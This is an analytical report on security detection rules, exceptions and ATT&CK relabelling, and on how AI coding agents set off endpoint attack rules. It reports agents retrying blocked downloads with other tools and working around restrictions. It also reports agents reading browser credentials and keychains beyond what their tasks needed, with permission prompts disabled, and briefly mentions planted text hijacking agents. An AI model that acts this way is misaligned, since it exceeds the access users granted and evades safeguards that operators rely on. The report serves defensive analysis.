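On 13 January 2023, Microsoft released a faulty update to the data Defender uses to recognise threats. The update caused the rule against Office macros calling Windows functions to match files that had nothing to do with macros, and Defender deleted them. AppRiver, a service provider that reposted Microsoft's incident notice, gives the start time as 08:51 UTC.

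Most of the deleted files were shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and on the taskbar. The fault could affect any application's shortcut. The applications were still installed, but many users had lost their usual way of opening them.

*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's account of the repair. Microsoft first advised customers to put the rule into audit mode, then released a corrected update. The update ended the false matches but did not restore the deleted shortcuts, so Microsoft also published a script that recreated Start menu shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected applications.

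The script had reached version 5.0 by 23 January. Later versions searched Windows backup snapshots and restored icons that users had pinned to the taskbar. Administrators had to distribute the script to their machines, and users had to log out and in again before it took effect. Administrators could also add missing applications to the script or repair each application separately. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users wrote their own fixes because they had trouble with Microsoft's.

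Only machines with the rule in block mode lost files. In audit mode, the same mistake could at worst have added false entries to a log. A false alert takes up some of an analyst's time but leaves the computer unchanged, whereas a wrong block interrupts work on every machine that has the rule before anyone has looked at it. Correcting the rule does not necessarily undo the damage, as the missing shortcuts showed.

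A careful trial in audit mode would not have protected these customers, because they could only have tested the rule as it was before Microsoft's update changed what it matched. An operator who lets somebody else's list of forbidden actions update automatically runs the same risk.

### Correct matches on legitimate work

The shortcut deletions came from a mistake that Microsoft could correct, but in the conflict with Configuration Manager the rule matches what Microsoft intended it to match. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "false positive" for harmless activity that a rule wrongly identifies as an attack, and calls a correct match that has a business justification a "benign trigger". Better rules can remove false positives, but they can remove benign triggers only if something in the record distinguishes the legitimate case from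 an attack.

Attackers often make an intrusion look like administration by using programs that are already on the machine, as Volt Typhoon did. This is known as living off the land. LOLBAS, a public project, lists Windows programs, scripts and libraries that an intruder can use in this way, including Certutil. An organisation could not block everything on the list, because the entries also have legitimate uses.

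Even an obscure program may have users who need it. CMSTP, for example, installs settings for remote network connections. CISA's *Disable or Monitor Connection Manager Profile Installer (CMSTP.exe)* warns that disabling the program may disrupt an organisation that uses it for a VPN, an encrypted connection to the office network.

CISA and partner agencies issued joint guidance on living off the land in February 2024. It recommends restricting tools and privileges where possible, but it also relies heavily on detailed logs and on defenders knowing what normal activity looks like, so they can notice departures from it. Similarly, ATT&CK lists no preventive measure for some techniques, including several ways of gathering information about a system. It describes these techniques as difficult to prevent because they abuse normal features of the system.

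Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give two everyday examples of benign triggers: a deployment tool that runs encoded PowerShell commands, and backup software that reads a disk directly. Intruders also encode commands to disguise them and read disks directly to get at protected files.

How much this matters depends on the technique. Hardly anyone has a good reason to read passwords out of LSASS, so an organisation can forbid it outright. A few people need PsExec, and an organisation can give them permission to use it. Logging is the realistic choice for commands that gather system information, such as ipconfig. ATT&CK does not sort its techniques this way, and the right response to many of them would differ between organisations.

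### What blocking every match would have stopped

The alert figures that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite come from Yang and colleagues, who studied the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre received an average of 134,738 alerts a day from its network monitoring tool between April 2018 and August 2020. Between December 2020 and July 2022, with better rules and some automatic blocking, the average was 24,965.

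The researchers worked out the causes of the alerts only for the second period, which had 578 days of data. The daily averages in the table are calculated from their totals.

| Cause | Alerts | Share | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | 6,832 |
| Justified activity | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | 12,209 |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | 5,922 |

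If the centre had refused every match, it would have refused about 12,200 justified ones a day, or more than 6,300 for each match that belonged to a successful attack. One break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and without it the ratio would be far higher. The period contained three successful attacks, so there were about 2.4 million justified matches for each. If the same share of matches was justified in the earlier period, there were about 66,000 justified matches a day, but nobody has classified those alerts.

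These numbers overstate the harm in one respect, because about 2.7 million of the justified alerts were only for information and involved no action to refuse. They were mostly reports that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. The remaining 4.4 million come to about 7,500 a day. Most of them came from security tests that the centre had arranged with outside companies, and another large group involved websites that the centre hosted for projects with other organisations. A single test can set off many alerts, so 7,500 refusals a day would interrupt fewer people than that.

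Blocking would also have had some benefit. In the attack with 1,101 alerts, the intruder got into a database server at 03:42 on 10 November 2021. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server started scanning other machines, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. An automatic block at the first alert would have ended the scanning almost three and a half hours earlier. The block would not have prevented the break-in, which set off no alert. The network alerts also failed to detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the centre suffered between 2018 and 2022.

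During the second period, the centre automatically blocked some traffic using patterns in which it had high confidence. This handled 44.9 per cent of the alerts. Yang and colleagues found that alerts on justified activity made up 17.5 of those 44.9 percentage points, so roughly two in five of these alerts had a legitimate explanation. The centre apparently found this acceptable, perhaps because interrupting a security scan does little harm compared with interrupting a payroll run.

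These results all come from network traffic at one research centre, which is unusually open to outside connections. Yang and colleagues warn that they may not apply to endpoint detection, so they can't be used to predict how often Microsoft's rules, or rules for an agent, would block legitimate work. But successful attacks are much rarer than ordinary work almost everywhere, so even a rule that matches only a small part of ordinary work can block far more legitimate actions than attacks.

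### Testing first and forbidding less

Supporters of blocking can fairly reply that no sensible organisation would block every match. Under Microsoft's procedure, many of the justified matches would have appeared in audit mode. For example, the outside security testers worked from known network addresses, so the centre could have exempted them before it blocked anything.

Finding the exceptions can take a lot of work, though. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers go through every category of alert, but nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained. Some departments were running scanners that the security team did not know about. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

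Narrower rules also help. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) finds that network detection rules create significantly more unnecessary work for analysts when they match a general characteristic, which rule writers expect to improve coverage, or when they look for indirect signs of an attack. When the researchers applied better design principles at a security operations centre, the workload fell and coverage was maintained.

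Some of those principles work only for alerts. Limiting how often a rule may raise the same alert saves an analyst's time, but a blocking rule that skipped repeated matches would let the repeated actions through. Distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones also saves time, but a blocking rule is applied before the action takes effect, when no one can tell whether it will succeed. Being specific about the forbidden action is useful for both alerting and blocking.

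Staged testing is harder to transfer to agents. Where Configuration Manager is in use, Microsoft recommends at least 60 days in audit mode for a rule that stops malware from using WMI to stay on a machine. That makes sense for management software, which tends to repeat the same operations. An agent may write new commands for each task, so two months of logs could easily lack a legitimate action that it needs later. Excluding the agent's program from the rule would also be too broad, because the exclusion would still apply when planted text had misled the agent. Warn mode depends on a person reading the notice, but an agent may be operating the screen.

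## The Sigma rule collection: how exceptions and relabelling pile up

Organisations seldom publish the exceptions they add to their detection rules, because an intruder could learn from them what the software ignores. Sigma's rules and their exceptions are public, and the project's version history keeps every earlier wording. Researchers can therefore check how often maintainers add exceptions and whether anyone later removes them.

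Two studies from 2026 use this history. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans examined how rule logic changes in Sigma and in Splunk's public collection. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran then used the Sigma part of that data to study what happens to exceptions.

### How often maintainers change a rule

Long and Evans traced the edits to 4,204 Sigma rules and 2,655 Splunk rules up to April 2026. Many edits, such as a corrected description, don't change what a rule matches. To find the ones that do, they turned each version of a rule into a tree of conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, and compared it with the next version. Maintainers had revised the logic of about 56 per cent of the rules in each collection, and the median for those rules was two revisions.

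Among rules at least three years old, about three in ten were revised more than two years after they were written. One Splunk rule looks for PowerShell started by certain Windows programs, which can mean that an intruder is moving between machines. Its maintainers left its logic unchanged for ten quarters, then added an exception for the client software of Configuration Manager, the product that also conflicts with Microsoft's rule on PsExec and WMI.

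Long and Evans also used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to label the apparent purpose of each revision. In Sigma, 41 per cent of revisions widened a rule and 30 per cent reduced false positives. The rest did both or had no clear direction. About 30 per cent of the revised Sigma rules had some revisions that widened the rule and others that reduced false positives.

One Splunk rule, for example, looks for new administrator accounts using two events, the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators' group. Its maintainers have repeatedly switched between a version that reports either event and one that requires both. Long and Evans think the two versions serve different priorities and might work better as separate rules.

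In 383 cases in Sigma, the next revision restored the rule's earlier structure, after a median of 114.5 hours. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that this median covers only changes that somebody reversed. It excludes, for example, an exception that a maintainer added in 2021 and nobody has touched since, so it doesn't show that correction is usually prompt.

### How to recognise a narrowed rule

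Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined the 8,234 revisions that changed the logic of a Sigma rule. Nothing in a rule file marks a revision as a new exception, so they compared three counts before and after each one:

- E, the number of exception conditions
- V, the number of values listed in those conditions
- S, the number of conditions that select activity for the rule to match

A condition tests one field of a log record, such as a program's file name, against one value or a list of values. If Δ stands for the change in a count, a revision narrows the rule when:

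ΔS ≤ 0, and either ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0

The exceptions grew, but the selecting conditions did not. Maintainers often add an exception to an existing list, so the values need a separate count. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer added one Windows program to the exceptions of a rule about reading LSASS memory. The rule had as many conditions as before, but it no longer matched that program. Of the narrowing revisions, 503 (31 per cent) were of this kind, and comparing rule structure alone does not show that they narrow anything.

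The condition on S prevents a different mistake, which is calling a rule narrower when it has gained exceptions but also covers more activity. This can happen when maintainers extend a rule to a new type of event and add an exception to stop the new part from firing needlessly.

| Effect of the revision | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left the exceptions unchanged | 5,861 | 71.2% |
| Narrowed the rule with more exceptions | 1,642 | 19.9% |
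| Rewrote exceptions with no net change | 354 | 4.3% |
| Withdrew exceptions | 304 | 3.7% |
| Widened the rule and added an exception for the new part | 73 | 0.9% |

To check the method, Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments, but could not decide on 27. Of the other 93, the method had classed 58 as narrowing, and Dhananjeyan agreed on 48 of those, a precision of 0.828. The method's estimated recall, the share of all narrowing revisions that it finds, was 0.911.

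The recall estimate is less certain than the precision estimate. It depends on 35 decided revisions from the other four groups, and only 13 of those came from the 5,861 revisions that left the exceptions unchanged. The method missed nothing among those 13, but a single miss would have lowered the estimate to about 0.70. The labels also all came from one person, who discussed 15 of the revisions with an AI assistant.

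The formula may also misclassify some revisions that widen a rule. Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that looks for renamed copies of system tools. When maintainers add a tool to its list of targets, they must also add an exception for the genuine tool under its usual name. The rule then covers more, but the formula would apparently count it as narrower, because a longer list of targets does not increase S. Errors like this might account for some of the ten cases where the hand label disagreed.

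The maintainers' comments are independent evidence that the method mostly finds what it should. Words such as "false positive" and "noisy" appear in 30.9 per cent of the comments that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could match to narrowing revisions, but in only 3.0 per cent of comments on revisions that neither narrowed a rule nor withdrew an exception.

### Exceptions that stay

Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. The additions affected 524 rules, so most rules never had an exception added. But of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer.

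The average rule had fewer than 0.1 net added exceptions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain the increase in exceptions. The median age of a rule when it gained an exception was 492 days, so exceptions do not come only from the first few months of testing.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could measure how long 1,584 of the exceptions lasted. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for the many exceptions still in place when the data ended, and estimate that 86.7 per cent remain in force after three years. Of the removals, 76 per cent came within the first year. The true share that rem ​ain may be somewhat higher, because their test can count the removal of another exception in the same rule as the removal of the one they were following.

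Sigma had the widest coverage of the four rule sets in the 2022 comparison. Its rules cover 329 techniques, a count that must include sub-techniques, but 84 of these have only one rule each. One might expect maintainers to take more care with such rules.

Exceptions on a technique's only rule were about as likely to still be in force (63 of 71, or 89 per cent) as exceptions on rules with some backup (1,093 of 1,268, or 86 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), though with only eight removals in the smaller group, the test could have missed a moderate one. These data show no sign that maintainers review the riskier exceptions first.

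### Why removal is nobody's task

One Sigma rule fires when a program loads a Windows library used to manage shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk. Backup software works with these snapshots, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. The rule therefore catches a lot of legitimate activity, and maintainers have added 27 exceptions to it. Twenty-four were still in force in April 2026, and maintainers had replaced the other three with the same exceptions spelled differently.

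For the first fifteen months, each exception named a single program. In October 2022, a maintainer added exceptions for whole folders, including the ones where Windows normally installs applications. A comment in the rule says that each organisation should replace that entry with the specific programs it uses, such as its backup software. The maintainer evidently knew that the exception was too broad for general use, but it was still unchanged three and a half years later.

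The maintainer's decision to add the exception is understandable. A maintainer can seldom remove the legitimate program that triggers a noisy rule. Rewriting the rule takes time and may be impossible if the program and an attack look the same in the log, and deleting the rule loses its coverage. An exception takes only a line or two, and the person adding it knows what the problem is.

To remove the exception later, somebody would have to find out why it was added, whether the program still behaves the same way, and whether anything else now depends on the exception. This is more work, and no false alarm prompts anyone to do it. As Dhananjeyan and Kumaran put it, "Removing is nobody's." They also suggest, but have not tested, that exceptions prevent their own review, because people tend to look at a rule again when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing on the activity they would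 need to reconsider.

Attackers can exploit exceptions, so leaving old ones in place is a security problem as well as a maintenance problem.

Many organisations inherit these exceptions. SigmaHQ, the project's public repository, lists more than twenty products and tools that use or integrate its rules. One of them, the monitoring platform Security Onion, updates its copy daily. An exception for a program on one contributor's network can therefore reach organisations that have never used the program. Some may remove it from their copies, but the public history doesn't record how many do.

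### When the catalogue itself changes

A rule may also need a new label when ATT&CK changes, even though its logic is still correct. According to MITRE's *Version History*, major versions of ATT&CK have come out every April and October since October 2020, with smaller corrections in between.

Version 18 of ATT&CK, released in October 2025, mainly changed the advice to defenders. Kovacs (2025), in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, reports that it introduced detection strategies and analytics. These replaced descriptive notes. In the post *From Text to Telemetry*, ipninichuck (2025), a member of Google's staff, writes that every analyst read those notes but no engineer could easily use them. The new entries gave rule writers more material but did not by themselves make any existing label wrong.

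MITRE also brings back entries it has withdrawn. Version 18 restored a mobile technique that had been out of use since version 7, and version 20 restored another that last appeared in version 11. Someone who had deleted a rule because MITRE withdrew its technique might have to write the rule again.

Version 19 caused more work when it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April 2026. The old tactic covered any way of avoiding detection, and CISA's copy of the definition includes both disabling security software and disguising data. MITRE now defines Stealth as concealment that leaves security controls intact. Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking those controls so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

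MITRE gave Stealth the old tactic's number, TA0005, and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. This can cause errors in software that refers to tactics by number. Suppose an operator's policy blocks every agent action labelled TA0005. Under version 18, this would stop an agent from switching off the antivirus program. Once the operator loads the version 19 labels, the same action is labelled TA0112, and the unchanged policy no longer blocks it.

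Some technique numbers changed as well. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that MITRE merged Impair Defenses, T1562, and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had based their coverage counts on technique numbers because these usually stay the same when MITRE renames a tactic, as the certutil rule's T1027 did.

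Sigma's maintainers relabelled the whole collection in a single change on 29 April, the day after the release. Detection.FYI's *attack.t1685* (2026) lists Sigma rules under the new technique number. Sumo Logic, a security vendor, took more than five weeks. Its *June 4th, 2026* (2026) announces new labels for 89 rules.

Elastic automatically updated the labels on its prebuilt rules, but customers had to relabel the rules they had written. For the merged techniques, they could replace the old number with T1685. For other rules under Defense Evasion, they had to decide whether the behaviour avoided detection or disabled a control, and some rules belonged under a different tactic. Customers also had to review their saved searches, because Elastic's alerts keep the label they had when the rule fired. A search for TA0005 can now return older alerts about disabled security software together with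 newer ones about concealment.

The October 2026 release was easier to keep up with. The enterprise part of version 20 has the same tactics as version 19, with five more techniques and four more sub-techniques. MITRE's release notes list no revoked enterprise techniques. Existing labels mostly still work, but anyone tracking the catalogue has to decide whether the new entries need rules.

### Which costs an agent policy would inherit

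Upkeep here consists of following the catalogue, tuning rules, and reviewing old exceptions, but only the first comes from using the catalogue. Anyone who keeps an agent policy organised by ATT&CK techniques would have to check it about twice a year. The work would vary a lot between releases and would also depend on what the labels are for. An outdated label may confuse people but does little harm if labels only help to explain refusals, whereas it can change the agent's permissions if labels determine what the agent may do.

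Software might take over some of the labelling. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to assign techniques to detection rules. The system first picks out details such as program and file names, searches the web for information about them, and writes a plain description of the rule. It then proposes techniques from the catalogue and discards those with low confidence.

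The researchers tested the system on 360 Splunk rules and compared its answers with Splunk's own labels. With GPT-4-Turbo, the best model they tried, it found an average of 75 per cent of the expected techniques for each rule, and 52 per cent of its suggestions were correct. Without the web searches, it found only 54 per cent of the expected techniques, because the text of a rule often doesn't reveal its purpose.

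These scores probably understate what is possible, partly because Splunk's labels are incomplete. For example, a rule for repeated account lockouts has the label Valid Accounts, but Wudali and colleagues think that Brute Force, the technique of guessing passwords, also applies. If the system had suggested Brute Force, the test would have counted it as an error. The model's training data also ended in December 2023, and newer models would probably do better.

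Even so, the study does not show that automated labelling reduces upkeep, because Wudali and colleagues did not measure how much time it saves or test it on moving labels from one version of the catalogue to the next. It might help most with that move, since customers with their own rules had to judge the rules' purpose by hand after version 19. It would not reduce the other two kinds of upkeep, because a new label does not change a rule's logic or exceptions.

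Anyone who maintains an agent policy would have to tune it, whether or not its rules come from ATT&CK. Elastic has already had to tune its detection rules for AI coding tools. Long and Evans found a median gap of 32 days between successive revisions of a Sigma rule that both reduced false positives, and 125 days between successive revisions that both widened the rule. If corrections to an agent policy also came 32 days apart, a mistaken refusal could stay in force for a month.

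Any policy with exceptions would also need the old ones reviewed, and this is probably the easiest of the three to neglect. Users notice when a policy refuses something legitimate, and they have a reason to ask for an exception. But if an old exception lets an agent do something it shouldn't, the task may finish without anyone complaining. The pressure to add exceptions could therefore be even more one-sided than in Sigma, although we can't estimate by how much from the Sigma figures.

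Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose three low-effort remedies but have not tested them. Each exception could have an expiry or review date. Software could warn maintainers before they narrow the only rule for a technique, and it could require a justification for any unusually broad exception. In an agent policy, however, an expiry date could make a task that worked yesterday fail until somebody renews the exception.

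## A week of Sophos data: coding agents that set off attack rules

Many computers that run coding agents also run endpoint detection, so security companies can see which of their rules the agents set off. One of these companies, Sophos, published an early count in July 2026, *When AI agents look like attackers*, which covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows computers. It counts the rules that fired on Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and similar products, or on programs they had started.

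Sophos wrote the rules to catch intruders, but it does not call any of this activity an attack. It thinks the rules mostly worked as designed. The agents did what the rules describe, much as administrators do when they trigger Microsoft's rule on PsExec.

### What the rules blocked and what they only recorded

Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Of the blocking hits, 56.2 per cent fell under the ATT&CK tactic Credential Access (stealing passwords and other secrets) and 28.8 per cent under Execution (running malicious code). Another 4.1 per cent came from a Sophos feature that has no equivalent in ATT&CK. In every such case that Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a program that had a low reputation score but did not appear malicious.

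The silent hits were distributed differently, with Evasion accounting for 38.5 per cent, Command and Control for 34.0 per cent and Execution for 11.1 per cent. Sophos explains that agents connect to the network, start other programs and write commands in ways that overlap with attackers' methods.

The difference between the two sets probably reflects Sophos's choices as well as the agents' behaviour. A vendor has good reason to let a rule block only if it expects few wrong blocks, so it is more likely to keep a rule silent if ordinary software often triggers it. The figure of 56.2 per cent therefore means that credentials were the most common reason for a block, not that more than half of the agents' suspicious behaviour involved passwords.

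That is still a problem for anyone drawing up a list of forbidden actions. Forbidding programs to read passwords from the Windows logon process causes little disruption, but agents apparently often have a reason to open a browser's store of passwords and cookies, so forbidding that would interrupt a lot of their work.

### Decrypting a browser's stored data

GStack is a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents, including one that lets an agent operate a browser. When Claude Code used this skill on a customer's computer, the skill started PowerShell to decrypt data that the browser had stored. Windows encrypts such data for each user's account, and programs running under that account, including both the user's agent and any malware, can use Windows to decrypt it. The rule that detects this behaviour accounted for 42.6 per cent of the blocking hits under Credential Access.

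The rule matched correctly, because PowerShell was decrypting browser credentials. Sophos thinks the purpose was almost certainly harmless, since the agent was automating a browser session for its user, but it still thinks the rule was right to fire.

Refusing an agent access to a browser's stored data seems justified unless the user has specifically asked for it. The data can include cookies that keep the user signed in to dozens of websites, and the agent's task may need only one of them. Even when the user has asked, this access gives the agent more than it needs.

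In a case that was harder to judge, Claude Code closed the running browser and started a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos does not give a definite answer on whether this was malicious, but says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The user had started Claude Code with its permission prompts turned off, so it did not have to ask before taking these steps.

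### Trying a second way to download Python

On another computer, Codex was trying to install Python. It began with certutil, which can also download files, and a rule blocked it. One second later, Codex tried again with a different save location. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations and then switched to a second download tool that comes with Windows, which another rule blocked.

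Both rules correctly detected a method that intruders often use, since these two tools can bring in malware. Here the purpose was harmless, because the file was the genuine installer from Python's own website. Most organisations would presumably let a developer's agent install Python, though they might want it to use an approved method. The two rules apparently responded to the tool, but a policy could allow the download based on the file's source.

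The rules' names suggest that Sophos files the first under Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading to other machines, and the second under Execution. If so, Sophos counts two attempts at the same download under different tactics.

Sophos finds the change of tool more significant than the download. A simple malicious script stops when its command fails, while a human intruder tries another method, so defenders could treat a change of method as a sign that a person was at work. Harmless agents now also try another method when a command fails.

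*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how agents react to restrictions. Twelve AI models, each running in an agent program, attempted 89 command-line tasks with no restrictions and then under two security policies. The stricter policy limited internet access to a list of approved sites, made most system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policies, so a blocked action looked to them like an ordinary error.

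Of the 2,051 runs under the stricter policy that had complete records, 675 hit at least one restriction. Runs that hit the limit on internet access hit it 10.5 times on average, but the agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that the researchers knew to be solvable under the stricter policy, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. The success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent, mainly because more runs timed out or ended with a wrong solution.

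For two tasks, the researchers also read 200 runs of one agent under the stricter policy. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled, and they attributed 97 per cent of the increase to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it. The agent succeeded about as often as before on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90 to 29 per cent.

These workarounds stayed within the policy because the operating system enforced the restrictions on every program the agent started. A list that blocks known methods one at a time gives weaker protection. Sophos stopped Codex at the second tool only because it had a rule for that tool too.

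A clear refusal might work better than an unexplained error, since the agent would know that the action was forbidden. Davidovich and colleagues did not test this. They also used only one benchmark, with three runs per task at each level, and their restrictions were common company controls rather than entries from ATT&CK.

### Writing to the startup folder

Cursor used a PowerShell script to try to add another script to the Windows startup folder, whose contents run each time the user signs in. Intruders use this folder to keep access to a computer after a restart. Sophos expects only trusted installers to write there, and its rule correctly blocked the attempt.

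The file's name suggests a connection with an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script and could not confirm its purpose or whether that purpose was harmful. The user might have asked for a program that starts automatically, or planted text might have misled the agent.

Asking the user seems the best response here, because the script would keep running long after the agent had finished, possibly without the user's knowledge. The question would help only if it included an explanation of what the script does, because the user would learn very little from "allow this file?"

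### An old rule and a new style of PowerShell

More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect PowerShell commands that format text in a particular way, which attackers used to mildly disguise their commands. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting and have been setting off the rule.

The pattern matched, but the formatting was no longer a sign that somebody was trying to hide a command. By Yang and colleagues' definition, these matches are false positives, whereas the browser and download cases were correct matches on justified work. Sophos does not describe what the agents' commands did. But formatting is a poor reason to refuse a command, and a policy would have to consider what the command does.

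Sophos has changed the rule to reduce these matches. The rule had become less precise without being edited, because a new group of users had started writing PowerShell in the same style. Anyone who copied it into an agent policy before the change would have copied the imprecise version.

### Which rules to tune

Sophos concludes that some rules will need tuning to recognise known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. Its examples of such activity are decrypting browser credentials, extracting entries from Credential Manager, writing to startup folders, and trying one built-in download tool after another.

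The Hacker News (2026) reports on the same data but classifies the behaviours differently. It treats an agent's repeated download attempts and the oddly formatted PowerShell as noise, but would stay strict about access to credentials. Everyone agrees that the Python download was harmless and that the rules matched correctly, but this does not settle whether an agent should be allowed to do the same again.

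For the noisy rules, The Hacker News suggests exceptions based on the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download source. An exception for the agent's process would be as broad as one of Microsoft's exclusions, and the article notes that harmless agents, hijacked agents and agents run by attackers now produce the same kinds of activity. An exception for reputable sources is narrower. It would have let Codex fetch Python from the official site but not a file from an unknown server.

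Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. This keeps them away from the user's credentials and makes their activity easier to distinguish from the user's own. But an agent meant to work in the user's own browser would lose some usefulness.

### How much one week of data can show

Sophos fairly calls its analysis a "first-pass, short signal dump". The data come from one vendor's customers during one week. The published figures are shares, and Sophos does not say how many agent sessions took place, so readers cannot work out how often an agent triggers a rule. Sophos also counts machines rather than events, so a computer on which a rule blocked fifty actions counts the same as one on which it blocked one.

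The number of machines is also missing and may have been small. Four rules accounted for all the blocking hits under Credential Access, with shares of 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent. These shares match counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47, though larger totals would also fit. If the total was 47, one more machine would have changed a share by about two percentage points.

Fishbein, a researcher at the security company Intezer, had a far larger dataset of about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations, of which roughly 73,000 (0.43 per cent) were related to AI tools. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1 per cent of them as noise, meaning legitimate activity that matched a rule, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks and 0.02 per cent as real attacks.

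That leaves only about 15 alerts for real attacks, none of them carried out by an organisation's own agent. The confirmed attacks Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies. For the rules most prone to false alarms on agents, 77 to 99 per cent of matches were benign. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application set off a ransomware rule.

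The 5.8 per cent is the closest available figure for behaviour that an organisation might want to forbid even though nobody intends harm. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token copied every secret in a Mac's keychain (Apple's password store) into a temporary file. But the main risk in this group was agents running with their permission prompts turned off. Users choose this setting, so forbidding individual techniques would not remove the risk.

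CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says that agents trigger detection leads, which are pieces of activity that the company's threat hunters may need to examine, at 2.5 times the rate that humans do. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026. However, CrowdStrike's summary of the report (2026) says that agent leads *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of human ones, which would not mean that agents trigger more leads than humans do.

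A lead is very weak evidence of an attack. CrowdStrike's hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, about one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike's comparison of agents and people does not adjust for how much work each did, so it cannot show that an agent is more likely than a person to do something suspicious in an hour of work.

All these counts also depend on someone's judgement of what the agent was trying to do. Suspicious activity that the user didn't know about used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Fishbein notes that analysts must now first check whether an agent was responsible. In one case, Cursor copied a process's memory by a method that attackers use to steal passwords. Fishbein thinks Cursor was probably trying to fix a fault, but still calls the result a serious risk.

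Sometimes the evidence does not show why an agent did something. On a Mac that Elastic examined in July 2026, a Claude Code session opened a tunnel that made a program on the computer reachable from the internet. It also sent login details to a tunnel address and installed startup items to keep the connection alive. Elastic concluded that this could be a user managing their own dashboard remotely or something more serious. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes an incident in which analysts went through Codex's session and chat logs to judge whether its instructions were legitimate.

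## Elastic's detection rules written for AI coding tools

Sophos's rules apply to whatever program performs an action, so analysts have to find out afterwards whether an agent was behind it. Elastic, one of the vendors in the 2022 comparison, also has rules that check whether the program is an AI tool. It wrote the first of these in December 2025, and the release note Elastic's *Update v8.19.12* introduces six. Five of them fire when an AI tool does one of the following:

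- opens a file that may contain passwords or similar secrets
- starts a compiler or packaging tool to produce a program
- connects to an unfamiliar domain
- connects to a domain with an ending that is common in malware campaigns, such as .top or .xyz
- encodes or compresses data and then uses the network

The sixth rule fires when an unfamiliar program changes an AI tool's settings file, whether or not that program is an AI tool. Elastic later added rules for AI tools started with their permission prompts turned off and for alerts on anything an AI tool has started.

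Most of these rules are meant to catch attackers who take control of a legitimate tool through planted text, a malicious plug-in or a poisoned MCP server (a program that gives an AI tool extra functions). Some of Elastic's assumptions about normal behaviour already look dated. The guide to Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* calls autonomous compilation by AI tools unusual, but a coding agent often has to compile a program to test its changes. The release note says that legitimate AI tools rarely encode data before using the network, but an agent does this when it compresses log files and uploads them for a colleague.

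### How the rule for sensitive files works

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a rule with three conditions and an exception. A program must successfully open, create or modify a file. The program must be on a list of about twenty AI tools, including Claude, Cursor, Codex and Copilot. The file's name must match one of 26 patterns. Nineteen match files that may hold credentials, such as browser cookies, saved logins and the Mac keychain. The other seven match configuration files that a command shell reads automatically when a session starts or, in one case, ends. Intruders edit these files to make their own commands run each time.

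The exception is for a Windows file called Local State, where many desktop applications keep settings. It is on the list of sensitive files because a browser's copy contains the key that protects its saved passwords.

Without the program list, almost every match would be ordinary activity, because browsers and shells constantly read their own cookie and configuration files. The rule ignores those programs, so its file patterns can be very broad.

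Elastic rates the rule high severity and lists two legitimate activities that can trigger it: security scanners that use AI, and code analysis that occasionally touches a credential file. The list seems short, because an agent that installs a programming tool may need to add a line to a shell configuration file so that the user can run the tool by name, and that edit would also trigger the rule.

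On Linux, Elastic's software reports only file creation, so an agent that reads an existing password file does not trigger the rule.

### Labels from two catalogues

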